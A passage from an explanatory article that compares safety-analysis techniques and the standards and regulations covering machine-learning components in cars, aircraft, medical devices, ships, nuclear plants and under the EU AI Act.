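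The case for keeping records is stronger, at least for a component that changes several times a year, because engineers can't update reasoning that was never written down. The objection applies better to long worksheets without evidence and to drafts that engineers receive before they have thought about the system. For the braking car, the engineers could write their own loss scenarios first and then use a model to look for any they had missed. After the detector is retrained, they could also use the model to list every entry that cites the old version, then decide for themselves whether 0.6 is still the right confidence limit.

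## Which techniques do safety standards ask for?

Engineers also keep hazard-analysis records because regulators and customers want them. Most safety rules require a hazard analysis but let the manufacturer choose the technique. FMEA and fault trees are the usual choices, STPA is normally an option, and Bayesian networks rarely appear. The rules for machine learning are newer, and some of the most important were still drafts in late 2026.

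### Cars

ISO 26262, which grades danger from QM to D, deals with faults. It calls for inductive analysis, which works forward from a fault to its effects, usually with FMEA. At the higher grades, it also calls for deductive analysis, which works back from an unwanted event to its causes, usually with a fault tree.

Under VDA's November 2025 guide to choosing methods, for example, engineers do an FMEA of every safety-related system. For grades B, C and D, they add a fault tree and a separate safety analysis of the software. At every grade, they finish by checking that the parts they treated as independent really are.

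The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 has no requirements specific to machine learning. ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, covers machine learning and gives STPA as one possible way to look for such insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members.

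The VDA guide is not binding either. It covers all the software in a car, including AI models, and describes 15 methods. Four of them are techniques compared here:

| Technique | Suitable for software? | Recommended for | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Yes | Finding weak points in the logic of a function and planning actions | Covers only the states and functions the team knows about |
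| HAZOP | Yes | Checking every parameter of a function that already has a detailed design | Doesn't rate the risks |
| STPA | Yes | Control software, embedded systems and automated functions | Documentation takes much longer, and ranking the results by number needs an FMEA as well |
| Event tree | To a limited extent | Following the consequences of an error in a self-contained component | Software has no reliable failure probabilities |

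The guide does not include Bayesian networks. For learned perception, VDA recommends that a team with machine-learning expertise carry out an analysis based on ISO 21448. One precondition is that the software architecture clearly shows how the software processes information and makes decisions, especially in learned functions. The emergency-braking car's engineers could show this for the braking software but not for the pedestrian detector.

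VDA does not follow its own advice about probabilities. Its worked event tree for a wireless software update to a brake controller gives every step a probability, such as a 1 per cent chance that the download fails and a 0.1 per cent chance that the controller fails to restart. The overall chance of success is 98.3 per cent, and the chance that the controller fails is about 0.1 per cent, or about 1,000 cars in every million updated. VDA concludes that the tree can support the argument in a safety audit, but the figures are only illustrations, and an auditor should ask where they came from before relying on them.

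### Aircraft

Aircraft makers follow ARP4761A, a 2023 guideline from the engineering society SAE. They start with a functional hazard assessment, which considers the failure of each aircraft function. They then use fault trees, FMEA and common-cause analysis to show that the design is safe enough. They can add STPA, but it doesn't replace these steps.

The hazard assessment also determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software. The levels of rigor run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing a standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, to fit into this system. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that the safety assessment of the whole aircraft stays largely the same. The new material covers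 data, training and the transfer of the trained model to the aircraft's computers.

SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release. Manufacturers cannot use it if the hazard assessment calls for a level above C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the target date has slipped from June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

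The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set a similar limit in its March 2024 guidance, saying it would at first accept no learned components at levels A or B. Aviation normally assigns level B to a function whose failure could kill a small number of people, so the limit would probably exclude a pedestrian detector that could cause a death by itself.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a third version of the guidance for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present.

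The US regulator, the FAA, prefers to learn from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The FAA and Collins agreed on the evidence needed to approve it, including the training data, the conditions of use and test results. The FAA is also concerned that the SAE and EUROCAE draft focuses on how engineers develop a model, with too little on how the finished model performs, which is also a weakness of process FMEA.

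EASA's plans could also affect teams that draft hazard analyses with a language model. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that an AI tool may need no approval if somebody fully and independently checks its output. If an organisation relies on the output for safety without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

### Medical devices

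ISO 14971 requires makers of medical devices to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and keep collecting information after the device is on sale. It does not prescribe a technique, but a companion report, ISO/TR 24971, describes several options, including FMEA, HAZOP, event trees and fault trees. The developers of the mammography robot could therefore use SHARD and STPA to meet the standard, provided they also covered the remaining steps.

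In 2023, the American and British standards bodies AAMI and BSI published 34971, a guide to machine learning. It keeps the ISO 14971 process and adds hazards to consider, such as unrepresentative data, users who trust the device too much, and models that change after release. A team could use these hazards as prompts in any of the techniques.

### Ships

Rules for automated ships mostly set goals. According to Neurohr and colleagues, DNV, a company that certifies ships, requires an automated or remotely operated vessel to be at least as safe as a conventional one. The International Maritime Organization was due to finish a code for autonomous ships in 2026. The first version is voluntary and also sets performance standards instead of prescribing solutions.

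Neurohr and colleagues also assessed which techniques could cover the hazards of a remote operation centre, where staff on shore monitor and sometimes steer automated ships. They considered four sources of hazards: data communication, the operators' displays and controls, the operators themselves, and functional insufficiencies, such as a display that shows old data without an adequate warning.

They judged that all five techniques could cover the first three sources, in some cases with an extension. Only HAZOP, Bayesian networks and STPA could also cover functional insufficiencies. They advise either using one broad method, such as STPA with suitable extensions, or combining a technical method with one designed for human factors.

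This was a preliminary judgement by experts, who did not assess how well each method covers a category. A cross in their table means only that nobody had yet applied the method to that category. The cross for FMEA already looks doubtful, because the ML FMEA lists missing training data as a failure mode, and missing data can cause a functional insufficiency. The cross for event trees is easier to defend, because an event tree doesn't identify the causes of its initiating event.

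### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators use probabilities and fixed rules together. In the United States, a company seeking approval for a new reactor design must submit a probabilistic risk assessment, which normally consists of event trees and fault trees. A common benchmark is that core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

The fixed rules apply however unlikely a failure is. For example, a safety system must still work if any single component in it fails. Designers also have to consider a software error that disables every copy of a digital protection system at once.

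No established nuclear standard covers learned components. In joint principles for AI published in 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators advise developers to design the surrounding system so that it limits the consequences of an AI failure. That design would include any handover from the AI to human operators.

### When a rule sets a number

A numerical target is useful only if engineers can show that a design meets it. For a rare failure of a learned component they usually can't, because the test would take too long and the result would hold for only one version and one mix of situations. Each sector has a different way round this:

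| Sector | Numerical target | Treatment of software and learned components |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | At grade D, fewer than 1 dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours | The target covers only random hardware failures; for functional insufficiencies, the manufacturer sets and justifies its own criterion |
| Aircraft | A catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours | Software gets an assurance level instead of a failure rate; EASA also wants cautious estimates for learned components |
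| Medical devices | Set by the manufacturer | If nobody can estimate the probability of harm, the manufacturer judges the risk by its possible consequences |
| Ships | At least as safe as a conventional ship | EMSA's method rates the worst outcome, the safeguards and the exposure |
| Nuclear plants | Core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years | Regulators are wary of very low failure rates for software and expect a different kind of backup |

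Leaving software out of the target, as ISO 26262 does, avoids inventing a number for it but can make the target misleading. If the braking car meets one pedestrian in its path every hour and has 2 collisions per million encounters, it hits someone once in 500,000 hours. That is 200 times as often as the target allows dangerous hardware failures. The car could still meet the target, because none of these collisions involves broken hardware. ISO 21448 limits such collisions only if the manufacturer chooses a strict criterion and has enough evidence that the car meets it.

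Under EASA's 2024 guidance, by contrast, applicants should use performance tests to estimate conservatively how likely each failure mode of the learned component is when a safety assessment needs numbers. They add a margin because the model may do worse on new data than on test data, then work out how the surrounding software changes the estimate. EASA warns that these error rates are averages and suggests looking for the conditions in which errors cluster. It also wants evidence that redundant components don't make the same mistakes.

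EASA acknowledges in a footnote that connecting probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more research. The approach is more reasonable because EASA excludes levels A and B, and the targets at level C are much less strict. Supporting a rate of 1 failure in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, rather than the billions needed for the strictest targets.

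SAE and EUROCAE instead describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. No pedestrian detector is correct on every image, so "correct" can only mean that the model meets the error limits in its requirements. Somebody has to choose those limits and test the model against them.

The medical approach is stricter. When manufacturers classify device software by risk under another standard, IEC 62304, they must assume that the software will fail. For the braking car, this would mean assuming that the detector misses the pedestrian and asking whether the radar and driver are good enough without it. This is a useful test of the barriers, but a better detector would not improve the result.

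In the Risk-Based Assessment Tool from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), analysts combine the severity of the worst outcome, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and how often the ship is in conditions that could lead to that outcome. This avoids estimating the probability of systematic failures. Neurohr and colleagues explain that the aim is to limit the consequences of a failure. But rating a safeguard as effective is also a judgement about probability, and here too analysts can overlook a shared cause.

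Where possible, the nuclear approach of adding a different kind of backup is the easiest to defend. At Sizewell B in Britain, a second system that uses no software backs up the computer-based protection system, so a programming error can't disable both. The braking car's radar is a similar backup, but only if the braking software is allowed to act on the radar alone.

### What the EU AI Act requires

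The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. They must:

- identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
- estimate the risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse
- take account of what they learn after the system is on the market
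- reduce the risks, and test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen beforehand.

The Act does not name FMEA, HAZOP, event trees, Bayesian networks or STPA, and it leaves the thresholds to the provider. Before the system goes on sale, providers must also write technical documentation that describes the design, the training data, the tests and the risk-management process. They must keep it up to date and retain it for ten years.

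These requirements do not apply directly to cars, aircraft or ships' equipment, but EU lawmakers must take them into account when writing rules for those products under existing sector laws. EASA proposed such specifications for aviation in November 2025. A second proposal, applying them to each area of aviation, was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The 2024 text applies the requirements directly to medical devices that need an outside body's assessment.

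The 2024 text of the Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should check the current law before planning around either pair of dates.
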